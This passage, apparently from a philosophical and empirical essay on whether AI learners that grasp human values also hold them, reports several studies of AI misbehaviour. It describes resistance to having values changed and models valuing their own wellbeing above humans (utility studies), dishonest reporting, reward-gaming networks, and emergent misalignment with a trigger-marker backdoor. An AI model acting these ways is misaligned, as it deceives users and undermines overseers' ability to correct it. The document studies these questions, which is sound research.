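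The opposite kind of case contains an injustice but no moral language. Ana and Ben each carry ten boxes, and their employer pays Ana £40 and Ben £10. If Ana instead carries 16 boxes and Ben carries four, the same payments are proportional to the work. Someone who believes in pay by results should now call the payments fair, while someone who believes in equal pay should still call them unfair. Swapping the two names should not change either verdict. A researcher could test a model's answers across hundreds of such changes, then check whether the activation along its fairness direction changes with the verdict or stays the same because every version is about pay.

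Testing a model on unfamiliar cases would make it harder for it to rely on stock phrases. One could invent creatures that live on sunlight, with larger ones needing twice as much as smaller ones, and ask a model to divide a sunny ledge among them. One could then ask which creatures would have grounds for complaint, and what would change if the larger ones had built the ledge. People might disagree about the best division, but they would agree on many of the considerations that matter. The test should require the model both to propose a division and to judge one, since a model that can do one may fail at the other.

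Success in all these cases would be good evidence that a model had the concept of fairness, but it would not show that the model could have formed the concept without people's help. To test that, researchers could remove explicit discussion of fairness from the training text and keep plain accounts of who did what, who received what, and who refused to cooperate afterwards. If a model trained on the remaining text distinguished fair divisions from unfair ones, it would have learned the distinction without anyone explaining it, though still from accounts of human behaviour.

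## Does grasping a value lead a learner to hold it?

A model might divide the sunny ledge well, identify which creatures had grounds for complaint, and still not care who got the light. Philosophers have long argued about whether a person could be like that. On the view associated with the 18th-century philosopher David Hume, a person could, because a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. Someone can believe that an antibiotic cures an infection and do nothing about it, since the belief gives a reason to act only to people who want the cure. Humeans think the belief "I ought to keep my promise" works the same way.

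The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) suggests that the dominant view is still the Humean one, that beliefs cannot motivate without a desire. But Humeans have to explain why people's motives follow their moral judgements so closely. Someone who decides that helping a stranger matters more than keeping a promise will usually lose the motive to keep the promise and feel moved to help instead. Humeans can explain this change by a lasting desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Their opponents think that the new belief can produce the new motive by itself, and that a person who feels no motive has failed to understand something. Both accounts fit most people, but they disagree about whether a machine that acquired the moral beliefs without the desire could be moved by them.

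### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) applied a similar idea to machines. According to his orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle" go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. He wrote "more or less" to allow for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

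The thesis can hold even if Hume is wrong and some moral beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override them, or be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays, and who therefore prefers agony next Tuesday to a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning around that preference.

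The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for inferring that hostile machines are likely from the claim that they are possible. A learner trained on human writing could in principle want only paperclips, but the thesis gives no estimate of how often training would produce one that does.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for danger from AI relies on two meanings of "intelligence". To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and see what else matters. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. But they think the orthogonality thesis is credible only for instrumental intelligence, the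 ability to find means to a given end. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can work out that it won't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but can't work out that some things matter more than Go. They ask why a program capable of that reasoning would not also reason about its own goal.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine could reflect on its final goal, but would have to judge that goal by the goal itself. If a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and will nearly always keep the one it has. It might change its goal if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and offered 10^17 paperclips in return.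 Häggström suggests that people revise their goals more readily because they don't know exactly what their goals are.

Dung adds in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the thesis is that intelligence is independent of goals, not that it is independent of skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligent machine might write the best ethics papers in the world and always judge correctly what it ought to do, yet have no motive to do it.

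These replies work well for a machine that already has one fixed final goal. Häggström admits some circularity in assuming that such goals are possible. Dung's evidence for them comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers choose a reward and the system learns to increase it. Developers can train a network to pursue almost any score in a video game, and some networks have learned to circle endlessly to collect points instead of playing as intended. But Dung leaves open whether just any reward could produce broad real-world competence, and whether networks trained in other ways have final goals.

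Language models are a harder case, because they learn most of what they know by predicting text. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. He argues that a mind needs values to tell it what is relevant, because otherwise it would have too many possibilities to search, and that language models avoid this problem by absorbing human values from text along with human knowledge. A model probably needs a sense of what people find important to answer them well, but grasping human values without holding them would be enough for that. Heylighen also argues that language models have no goals of their own.

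### The amoralist

Häggström concedes that his argument would fail if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and be moved to follow. Whether such truths exist is a separate question from whether judging something right motivates an agent to do it. Bromwich (2013) defines *motivational internalism* as the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something will necessarily be motivated to do it. Externalists deny this. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 41 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45 per cent accepted or leaned towards externalism.

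The standard counterexample to internalism is the amoralist. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent advice about what people owe one another but feel no inclination to follow it. If the professor sincerely believes the advice, internalism is false. Internalists usually accept that someone could behave like this, but deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgements. Richard Hare suggested that such people use "ought" in inverted commas, roughly to report what others consider obligatory. Some internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational.

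Dung points out that internalism offers little protection from a dangerous machine. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strict internalist would conclude that it had not made a sincere moral judgement. Internalism restricts how we may describe the machine but does not limit what it can do. If grasping a concept means being able to apply it correctly, the amoralist grasps *ought* as well as anyone.

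Internalism also does not guarantee that a motive will be strong enough to produce action. The small model judged that Dana should report the honest waiting time, but often entered a false one when acting in her place. This behavior is compatible with both theories. An internalist could say that the model never sincerely judged that honesty was required, or that it had some motive to be honest but the bonus outweighed it.

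### McDowell on kindness

John McDowell's argument in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) implies that a learner that didn't care about a value might be unable to apply the concept correctly. A kind person, he argues, reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason. If the person also needed an incentive, such as a good reputation, the act would not count as kind. McDowell infers that noticing what the situation requires fully explains the act, so the virtue is just this sensitivity. On his view, anyone who fails to act must see the situation less clearly, because some other desire has clouded their view of it. For instance, when courage requires staying, a brave person does not weigh the danger against the reasons to stay, because the danger does not seem to them to be a reason to leave.

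McDowell also argues that nobody can reduce a moral outlook to a set of rules. However carefully someone drafted the rules, following them mechanically would sometimes seem wrong. This raises the question of how people get from a few examples to new cases. McDowell borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein that resembles Goodman's *grue*. A pupil told to keep adding 2 makes no mistakes up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists on having done the same thing throughout. The numbers up to 1,000 don't rule out the pupil's interpretation of the rule. On McDowell's account, most of us extend examples in the same way because we share interests, feelings and a sense of what is similar to what.

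Kindness has no formula, so we depend on that shared sense even more. It may be kind to tell one friend the truth about a bad performance and to keep it from another. Perhaps only someone who cares how each friend will feel would see both acts as kind.

*Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* describes a rival analysis by Charles Stevenson and Hare. On their view, "kind" means that an act has certain purely descriptive features and that the speaker approves of it for having them. A machine could then learn the features without the approval. But McDowell's argument implies that no list of features would let an outsider sort new cases as kind people do. If so, a learner could not have the concept of kindness without the point of view that goes with it.

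Language models can now help test this. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar thinks current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. They didn't need to be given a definition of kindness, which fits McDowell's view that people learn such concepts from examples. The examples also came from people who had the relevant concerns, which helped the models find the pattern. But Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and has worked mostly on the ability.

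A defender of McDowell could say that the models would go wrong on sufficiently unfamiliar cases, as some older ones did when they condemned people for shaving an elder's beard. Alternatively, the models might really share our point of view, but that is hard to reconcile with how readily they abandon it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, instructed four open models to act evil, without changing any weights. Another model scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 100, and the average was 50. A model can use the same knowledge of what hurts people to avoid hurting them or to hurt them deliberately. Crude malice takes less understanding than kindness, so this result is only modest evidence against the strong version of McDowell's claim.

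McDowell's wording allows a weaker version. He writes that to understand why people act as they do, we must "share, or at least comprehend" their view of what matters in the situation. A novelist who writes both a kind character and a cruel one has to see each scene as each of them would. Language models do something similar when they predict what different characters will say. On this reading, a learner must be able to take up the kind person's point of view to recognise kindness in new cases, but need not live by it.

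Lazar raises a related question about sentimentalism, the family of theories that base moral judgement on feeling. A system that made good moral judgements without any feelings might be a counterexample. But if its judgements depended on internal states that work like emotions, as the *blissful* and *hostile* directions in Claude seem to, sentimentalists could claim some support.

### Are human values easy to learn?

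Even if a learner can grasp a value without holding it, ordinary training might tend to produce both. Some people who work on alignment expect this. They argue that a model must learn early what people consider good or bad, because so much human writing depends on it. When developers later reward helpful and honest answers, training can connect the model's conduct to this knowledge, which should be easier than building a new goal. On this view, human values would guide the model well before it was capable enough to do great harm.

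Good moral understanding could also protect people from their own careless instructions. Heylighen recounts a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a machine told to maximise happiness measures it by smiles and fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. A language model has been trained on enough text to identify this as an outcome nobody wants. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), drawing on work by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, argues that such models are much less prone to exploit badly specified goals because they understand morality.

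Critics reply that a learner can learn to evaluate things by a value without coming to care about it, as a confidence trickster does. The rewards in post-training do not determine which distinction guides the model either. A model rewarded for honest answers may come to value honesty, or it may learn to write whatever its raters will believe. Both lessons fit the training examples unless some include cases where the raters are wrong. Human writing contains a great deal about how to win approval, so the second lesson may be just as easy to learn. The argument from ease needs evidence that human values are easier to learn than the alternatives, and that training leads models to act on them.

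### Emergent misalignment

Some of the most relevant evidence was found by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant wrote insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model about unrelated topics, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave users dangerous advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. A person who spent months writing faulty code might become a bad programmer, but probably wouldn't come to support enslaving humanity.

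Betley and colleagues also trained a model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. That model showed almost no misalignment, so the flaws in the code were not enough to cause it. It seems to have mattered that, in the original examples, the assistant was harming someone who trusted it. Another model was trained to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request, and its answers on other subjects were misaligned mainly when the marker was present.

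Both "write insecure code" and "behave badly" fit the 6,000 examples, so which one a model learns depends on its inductive bias. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that this bias favours the general lesson. Models trained on bad medical advice also began to behave badly on other subjects. To produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, the researchers had to penalise changes to its answers elsewhere. The general solution also fitted the training data more efficiently and was less affected by small disturbances to the network. One possible explanation is that the model already distinguishes broadly between good and bad conduct. Learning to behave badly in general may then take a smaller change than learning an exception for medicine.

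In August 2026, Li and colleagues argued that the effect is less general than it first appeared. They trained six open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and data. They also took 822 questions from a public chatbot site and measured how far each lay from the training data in the original model's representations. The distance was

distance = 1 − cos θ

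where θ is the angle between the model's activity on the question and its average activity on the training prompts. They sorted the questions by distance into groups of up to 20, then averaged the harmfulness of the trained model's answers in each group.

The further a group of questions lay from the training data, the less harmful the answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before the training, the correlation was −0.07. Averaging over groups removes a lot of noise, so distance would predict the harmfulness of a single answer less well. For the three kinds of advice, the nearer questions were also more open-ended, which left more room for harmful answers. That was not true of the insecure code, so open-endedness can't explain the whole pattern.

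The form of the training examples also mattered. One set taught models only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but it too led to misaligned answers on other subjects. Li and colleagues rewrote this set and the medical advice as code, so that, for example, a function named "preferred_music_style" returned the sentence about the recorder. Changing the format while keeping the content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 per cent.

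Soligo and colleagues had earlier suggested that models trained on different kinds of bad data acquire nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues found this only when the data had a similar format. The table gives the average cosine between directions from initially identical models trained on different data.

| Original model | First training set | Second training set | Cosine |
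|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice | Risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | Unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | The same advice as code | 0.46 |

In Qwen, the direction for bad medical advice was closer to the direction for odd tastes than to the direction for the same advice written as code. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction from its activity reduced this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3 per cent.

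These results make it unlikely that emergent misalignment works by flipping a single switch from good to bad. They also cast doubt on whether the broad distinction is moral. Liking bad recorder music isn't immoral, so the models may be learning to give answers that people would dislike, some of which happen to be harmful. That would be much less useful for a model to learn than the difference between right and wrong.

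However, distance predicts where the misalignment spreads but doesn't explain the form it takes. Training on insecure code made some of the model's answers malicious, when it could have made the model careless or incompetent on nearby questions. The model must therefore already have represented some connection between harming a programmer and harming other people. The directions in the table describe changes in models' behavior, and models that changed in different directions might still use the same concept when they judge someone else's conduct.

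Whatever the connection between grasping a value and holding it, a small amount of text can change how a model behaves. Betley and colleagues needed only a few thousand examples to make GPT-4o behave badly, and Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples could largely restore a misaligned model. Li and colleagues found large changes in harmfulness when they added a few random fragments of text to the end of a question. Distance from the training data didn't reliably predict these changes.

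Emergent misalignment therefore gives some support to both sides of the argument about easy values. If bad conduct in one area spreads to others, good conduct may spread too, so developers might not have to teach a model how to behave in every situation. But the same training method can lead a model that knows what people want to behave helpfully or harmfully. This weakens Heylighen's case for exempting language models from the orthogonality thesis, because models that had absorbed human values from text began to act against them after a little more training, yet could still give coherent answers.

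A direct test would compare a model's judgements about other people with its own conduct, before and after such training. Researchers could ask the model whether a described act was kind, then put it in a situation that called for kindness. If the model behaved worse after training but still judged accurately, even in unfamiliar cases, it would resemble the amoralist that externalists describe. If its judgements also became worse, that would fit McDowell's view that someone who stops acting kindly no longer sees the situation clearly.

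## Would a learner with a different history acquire human values?

Most people care, at least a little, about being kind and fair. If human values like these came from accidents in our past, a learner with a different past would probably lack them. But if they solve problems that any social creature faces, even very different learners might acquire them.

### Kindness as an accident

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that kindness was an accident. They start with why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on a toe. Our ancestors, they suggest, needed to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Other brains are hard to predict, but our ancestors could use their own similar brains as models by imagining themselves in someone else's position. They came to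 feel some of what they imagined, so another person's pain hurt a little. Friendship, romantic love and family love later blurred into a general goodwill, because evolution produced shortcuts in animals that were not yet clever enough to reason out whom to help.

A neural network does not start with a brain like ours. It has no toes, so it can't discover that stubbing a toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. Yudkowsky and Soares compare expecting kindness from such a system to expecting a robot arm to be full of blood. Biological arms need blood, but a motorized metal arm works well without it.

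They add that culture was also a matter of luck. The Christian belief that all people are equal before God helped end slavery, and they doubt that people would have reached the same moral view whatever path history had taken.

People wince at others' injuries, religious belief played a part in the abolition of slavery, and networks start without a humanlike brain. Those claims are well established, but the account of how empathy evolved is conjecture. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce it with "One guess" and offer no direct evidence that a shortcut caused different kinds of love to blur together.

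Even if the whole account is true, it describes only one route to kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there are others, but would not be shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about creatures unlike themselves. They think kindness is much less likely in an AI trained on artificial tasks and human text. These are judgements, because nobody can measure from a single history how often other histories would end the same way.

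The argument also fits language models less well than other networks, because a language model uses the same network to predict human characters and to produce its own answers. The emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found using stories also shifted Claude's own preferences. So something like the leak that Yudkowsky and Soares describe could happen in a machine, though the model could take on a cruel character's feelings as well as a kind one's.

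### Dividing a cake

The philosopher Brian Skyrms argued in 1996 that fairness, at least, might have a more general origin. Two people find a cake that neither has a special claim to, and each demands a share without knowing what the other will ask for. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, they get nothing.

Self-interest alone doesn't tell two people dividing a cake what to demand. If one person is going to demand 90 per cent, the other can do no better than demand 10, so any two demands that add up to the whole cake are stable. Yet *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms 1999) reports that people who play this game in experiments split the money equally.

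Suppose that the only possible demands are a third, a half and two thirds. The table shows what a player receives.

| Player's demand | Partner demands 1/3 | Partner demands 1/2 | Partner demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (modest) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 (fair) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 (greedy) | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

In a population where everyone demands half, each player gets half. A newcomer who demands a third gets only a third, and one who demands two thirds gets nothing, so others have no reason to copy either. A population where everyone demands a third is not stable, because a newcomer who demands two thirds would get twice as much as everyone else.

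A population that is half modest and half greedy is also stable. Modest players always get a third, and greedy players average a third because they get two thirds half the time and nothing otherwise. A fair newcomer would average only a quarter, getting a half from modest players and nothing from greedy ones. Everyone is worse off than in the fair population, but no player can do better by changing only their own demand.

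Which state a population reaches depends on where it starts. Skyrms used a standard model of evolution in which successful strategies spread:

new share = old share × (strategy's average payoff / population's average payoff)

This can describe either genetic inheritance or people copying whoever does well. If a third of the population starts with each strategy, modest and fair players both average 1/3, while greedy players average 2/9. In the next round, the greedy share falls to 1/4 and the other two rise to 3/8. Because there are fewer greedy players, fair players now average 3/8, more than modest ones. After two more rounds, fair players make up about half of the population, and they eventually take it over. But whenever more than a third of the population is greedy, modest players do better than fair ones, and the population may end up in the unequal mixture.

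In *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation*, Wagner (2012) ran this three-demand game from 50,000 random starting points, and about 71.7 per cent led to equal division. Equal division is somewhat less likely when finer divisions are possible. When Alexander and Skyrms had populations divide ten dimes, 62 per cent reached equal division, and 27 per cent ended with some players demanding four dimes and others six.

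Equal division becomes far more likely if players tend to meet others who use the same strategy. Suppose a share p of the population uses a strategy, and each user has a probability p + ε(1 − p) of meeting another user. Here ε is 0 if meetings are random and 1 if users meet only each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, equal division is almost certain to evolve once ε reaches 0.2.

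Bargaining with neighbours has a similar effect. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a grid, where each bargained with eight neighbours and then copied the most successful one. Fair division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of trials, after an average of about 16 rounds. A fair player surrounded by other fair players earns 8 × 5 = 40 dimes per round. A player who demands six at the straight edge of a fair patch gets nothing from the three neighbours who demand five, and so earns at most 5 × 6 = 30 dimes, so the patch grows.

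Wagner added a step in which players must cooperate to produce the cake, though each can instead work alone for a smaller but certain reward. If working alone yields more than a third of the cake, nobody gains by accepting the modest share, so the unequal mixture is no longer stable. Some populations never cooperate, but among those that do, equal division is more common than in the original game.

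The results depend on these details. Greedy players would do best by seeking out modest ones, so letting people choose their partners need not bring fair players together. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Vicario show in *Memory retrieval in the demand game with a few possible splits* that unfair conventions can emerge in fair settings when two groups draw on different amounts of remembered information. *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* objects that the results change greatly once one models the genes behind each strategy, but this objection does not apply to the version in which people copy one another.

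### From fair behaviour to fair-mindedness

The players in Skyrms's model have no values. They simply make a fixed demand, and the population changes around them. Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, comes closer to the question of values by giving some players a dislike of inequality. These players judge an outcome by

own share − α × |own share − partner's share|

where α measures how much they dislike inequality. If α is 0.25, getting 2.5 units while the partner gets 7.5 is worth 2.5 − 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, while an equal split of the same ten units is worth 5 to each. The other players care only about their own share.

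Torsell modeled two types of player, one of which disliked inequality. Pairs of players bargained repeatedly and learned from each other's past demands. Each type then spread according to how many units it earned, regardless of how satisfied its members were. The players who disliked inequality took over the population under a wide range of assumptions, however few there were at the start. The result depended on how quickly different pairs agreed and on what they agreed to. A real preference for equality can therefore spread because it helps players who have it bargain well. But Torsell chose the two types in advance, so the model doesn't show that learners would develop this preference on their own.

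These models also leave much of human fairness unexplained. Their players are interchangeable, so equal shares are the same as shares proportional to work. One proposal is that proportional shares evolve when people can choose their partners, because someone who does most of the work for half the reward can leave for a better offer.

The players are also equally powerful. David Hume wrote in 1751 that if we lived among creatures too weak ever to resist us, we should treat them gently, but we would not be bound by justice. A machine that could take the whole cake would have the same advantage over people. Fairness that evolved because it benefits equals gives such a machine no reason to share.

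### Sixty societies

The theory of morality-as-cooperation predicts that people everywhere will approve of behaviour that helps them cooperate. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested this prediction in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* by searching 3,460 paragraphs about 60 societies, written by anthropologists and other observers, for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

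Of the 962 judgements, 961 were favourable. In the one exception, the Chuuk of Micronesia admired people who stole openly, because it showed they were not afraid of anyone. Seven other passages showed that the Chuuk generally approved of respecting property.

The evidence is weakest for fairness, which appeared in fewer societies than any of the other six. The raters also had trouble recognising it. At first they agreed that it was present in 22 paragraphs and disagreed about 185, largely because one rater counted any praise for sharing as fairness. They settled these differences by discussion. The definition included both equal division and division according to effort, so societies could agree that fairness is good and still disagree about what is fair.

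The survey is strong evidence against the view that morality varies without limit between cultures. It is much weaker evidence about minds in general, because all 60 societies are human. They may approve of the same behaviour because they face the same problems, or because they inherited the same social instincts. Comparisons with other species can help distinguish these explanations.

### Cucumbers and grapes

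Curry and colleagues cite experiments with other primates as evidence of a sense of fairness outside our species. In the best known, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal (2003) taught capuchin monkeys to trade a token for a slice of cucumber. The monkeys usually made the trade. But when they saw a neighbour get a grape, which capuchins prefer, for a token, they often refused the cucumber or would not hand over their own token. They refused even more often if the neighbour got the grape for nothing.

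A monkey might refuse cucumber because it has just seen a grape, which has nothing to do with fairness. In 2017 Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested another explanation in chimpanzees, that they were disappointed in the experimenter for not giving them the better food. The chimpanzees refused the worse food more often when a person handed it out than when a machine did, but the presence of another chimpanzee made no difference. In 2024 Oded Ritov and colleagues combined data from more than 20 studies of many species and found no evidence that animals refused food because another animal had received something better.

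That analysis covered only experiments in which animals accept or refuse food, so animals might still show a sense of fairness in other ways. Even the original result showed only part of what people mean by fairness. The monkeys objected to getting less than a neighbour, as a purely selfish animal might, but someone who cares about fairness also objects to getting more.

If the later analysis is right, living in groups and cooperating are not enough to produce human fairness, since capuchins and chimpanzees do both. A positive result would have been hard to interpret anyway, because monkeys and people might have inherited a sense of fairness from a common ancestor. More distant relatives, such as crows, would be a better test of convergence.

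### Care for the young

Bargaining can't explain why people care for those who have nothing to offer in return. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, points out that a father can't bargain with a helpless infant. He comes to count the child's interests among his own. Human children need an unusual amount of care, and people evolved to share the work among grandparents, siblings and unrelated adults. Many religious traditions teach people to extend the same care to everyone.

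This account gives kindness a different source from the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose, and one that is easier to check against other animals. Birds and mammals evolved parental care separately, so it isn't unique to our line. But parental care evolves only where offspring do better with help. A sea turtle buries its eggs and leaves, and nothing in its way of life would favour looking after them. Most artificial learners have no offspring to care for.

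Gopnik suggests that people may need to raise intelligent machines as they raise children, by passing on values while leaving room for new ones. Yudkowsky and Soares argue against proposals like this that an upbringing works because of how it interacts with a human brain. A kitten raised in a loving family gets much the same affection as the children but doesn't acquire their morals.

### Learned values and innate drives

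Two accounts of how people acquire values also disagree mainly about how much an upbringing can do without the right kind of brain. In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed one of them, *shard theory*, in which values form largely from experience. The brain starts with fairly simple rewards, such as pleasure in sweet food, and strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to them. A child who has fun with a friend becomes more likely to think of that friend and seek them out. Over time, many such tendencies, or shards, influence the child's plans, and some become values the child would act to protect.

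On this theory, a brain's design affects values mainly through what it finds rewarding and what it can do. Deafness, for example, should affect someone's values the same way whether the cause is in the ear or the brain. A person with a dog's sense of taste would come to value different foods, and one who could never learn to read would not come to value reading.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's design bears on AI safety, agrees that much of the brain learns from scratch, but he thinks older parts, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, contain specific social drives that make other people's feelings matter to us. Without these drives, a child with the same upbringing might learn to understand people very well and still not care about them. Twin studies give this view some support. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues found that genes strongly influenced callousness in seven-year-olds.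 But genes can also act by changing a child's experiences.

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) divide human values into human intelligence, thousands of years of culture, and drives that we share with other mammals. They suggest building an AI around the mammalian drives and letting it learn the rest from books, films and the internet.

Shard theory, like the other account, requires rewards for values to begin forming. The two accounts differ over how much social content those rewards must have, so they make different predictions about machines.

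| | Network without social drives | Network trained on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | It values whatever its rewards reinforce, which may include cooperation if cooperating led to reward | It already has human concepts, so rewards in post-training can build human-like values around them |
| Byrnes | It learns to predict and use others but does not care about them | It imitates people's kindness, but this may not last if it later learns mainly from rewards that have no social content |

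On a third view, most of what people call their values are ideas they absorbed through language, only loosely connected to innate drives. That would explain how a book or an argument can change what someone cares about. It would also make language models more like us, because they learn from much the same material. But a person who is moved by a book already has feelings it can appeal to, so such cases can't show how the book would affect a reader without such feelings.

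Today's language models don't settle the question, because both accounts are compatible with their kind answers and with how easily training on a few thousand examples of insecure code can make them malicious. A better test would be a learner that has never read human text and has to live with others.

### Agents trained together

Researchers have trained such learners in simple games. Torsell cites 1995 work by Alvin Roth and Ido Erev on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Even pairs of the simplest learners, programs that just repeated whatever had worked before, could settle on fair divisions.

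In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of neural networks in two richer games. In one, the agents gathered apples and could use a beam to briefly knock each other out of the game. They mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to attack when apples were scarce. In the other game, both agents received a larger reward if they were close together when one of them caught the prey, and they learned to hunt together. Whether the agents learned to cooperate or fight depended on whether cooperation benefited each of them.

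Cooperation is harder to learn when its benefits come only in the long run. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better in any single round by betraying the other. Jakob Foerster and colleagues (2018) found that ordinary learners ended up betraying each other. When each agent instead took into account how its actions would change what the other learned, they learned to cooperate by answering cooperation with cooperation and betrayal with betrayal. This supports the idea that capable learners can discover reciprocity without human examples. However, the agents were still maximising their own rewards, so they had no reason to cooperate with a partner that could not retaliate.

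Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) gave agents a social drive. In one of their games, apples grew only if somebody cleaned a river, and cleaning earned no reward. Selfish agents left the river dirty and soon had few apples. The researchers then reduced an agent's reward whenever that agent was doing better or worse than the others, much as in Torsell's formula. Groups with this dislike of inequality kept the river cleaner and gathered more apples. The result fits Byrnes's view that social drives matter, although the researchers had supplied the drive themselves.

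The following year, Jane Wang and colleagues, also at DeepMind, let a process like natural selection shape the drives instead. Each agent learned during its lifetime from an internal reward, and the rewards evolved over many generations. When the researchers mixed agents at random and selected those that gathered the most for themselves, the groups did poorly. Groups did much better when cooperative agents played together, or when selection favoured rewards that helped the whole group. As in Skyrms's model, cooperation evolved more easily when cooperators met one another. The drives that evolved were useful to groups of similar agents gathering apples, and nothing in the game would have favoured concern for anyone outside the group.

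## Do today's models share values with one another and with people?

Researchers can compare the values of today's language models by asking them to choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. For each pair of outcomes, they asked the model to answer only "A" or "B". They asked every question in both orders, so a model that answered "A" both times would count as indifferent between the two outcomes.

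They then looked for a utility function, a set of numbers that would explain the choices. Because a model's answers can vary, they gave each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Suppose a parrot has a mean utility of 1, a kayak has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The fraction equals 1, so the model should choose the parrot 84 per cent of the time. A program adjusts the means and variances until the predicted choices fit the real ones as well as possible.

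No utility function can fit circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a kayak, the kayak to a bicycle and the bicycle to the parrot. A model that answered at random would give circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three options. The largest models did so in fewer than 1 per cent. Larger models also had utility functions more similar to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping pretraining data.

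Many people would reject some of these preferences. To compare quantities, the researchers modelled the utility of N lives in a country as a ln N + b. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, but they also tended to be more averse to gaining power by force.

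The logarithm makes these exchange rates very sensitive to differences in utility. If a is the same for both countries, a rate of ten to one means a utility gap of a ln 10, and halving that gap reduces the rate to about three to one.

A model's utilities shift with the task it is doing, so a single figure such as ten to one describes the model in only one setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed (an average rank correlation of 0.96), but for the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there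 when it was writing the school essay, but it did so for none of them when it had no task.

### Are the preferences coherent?

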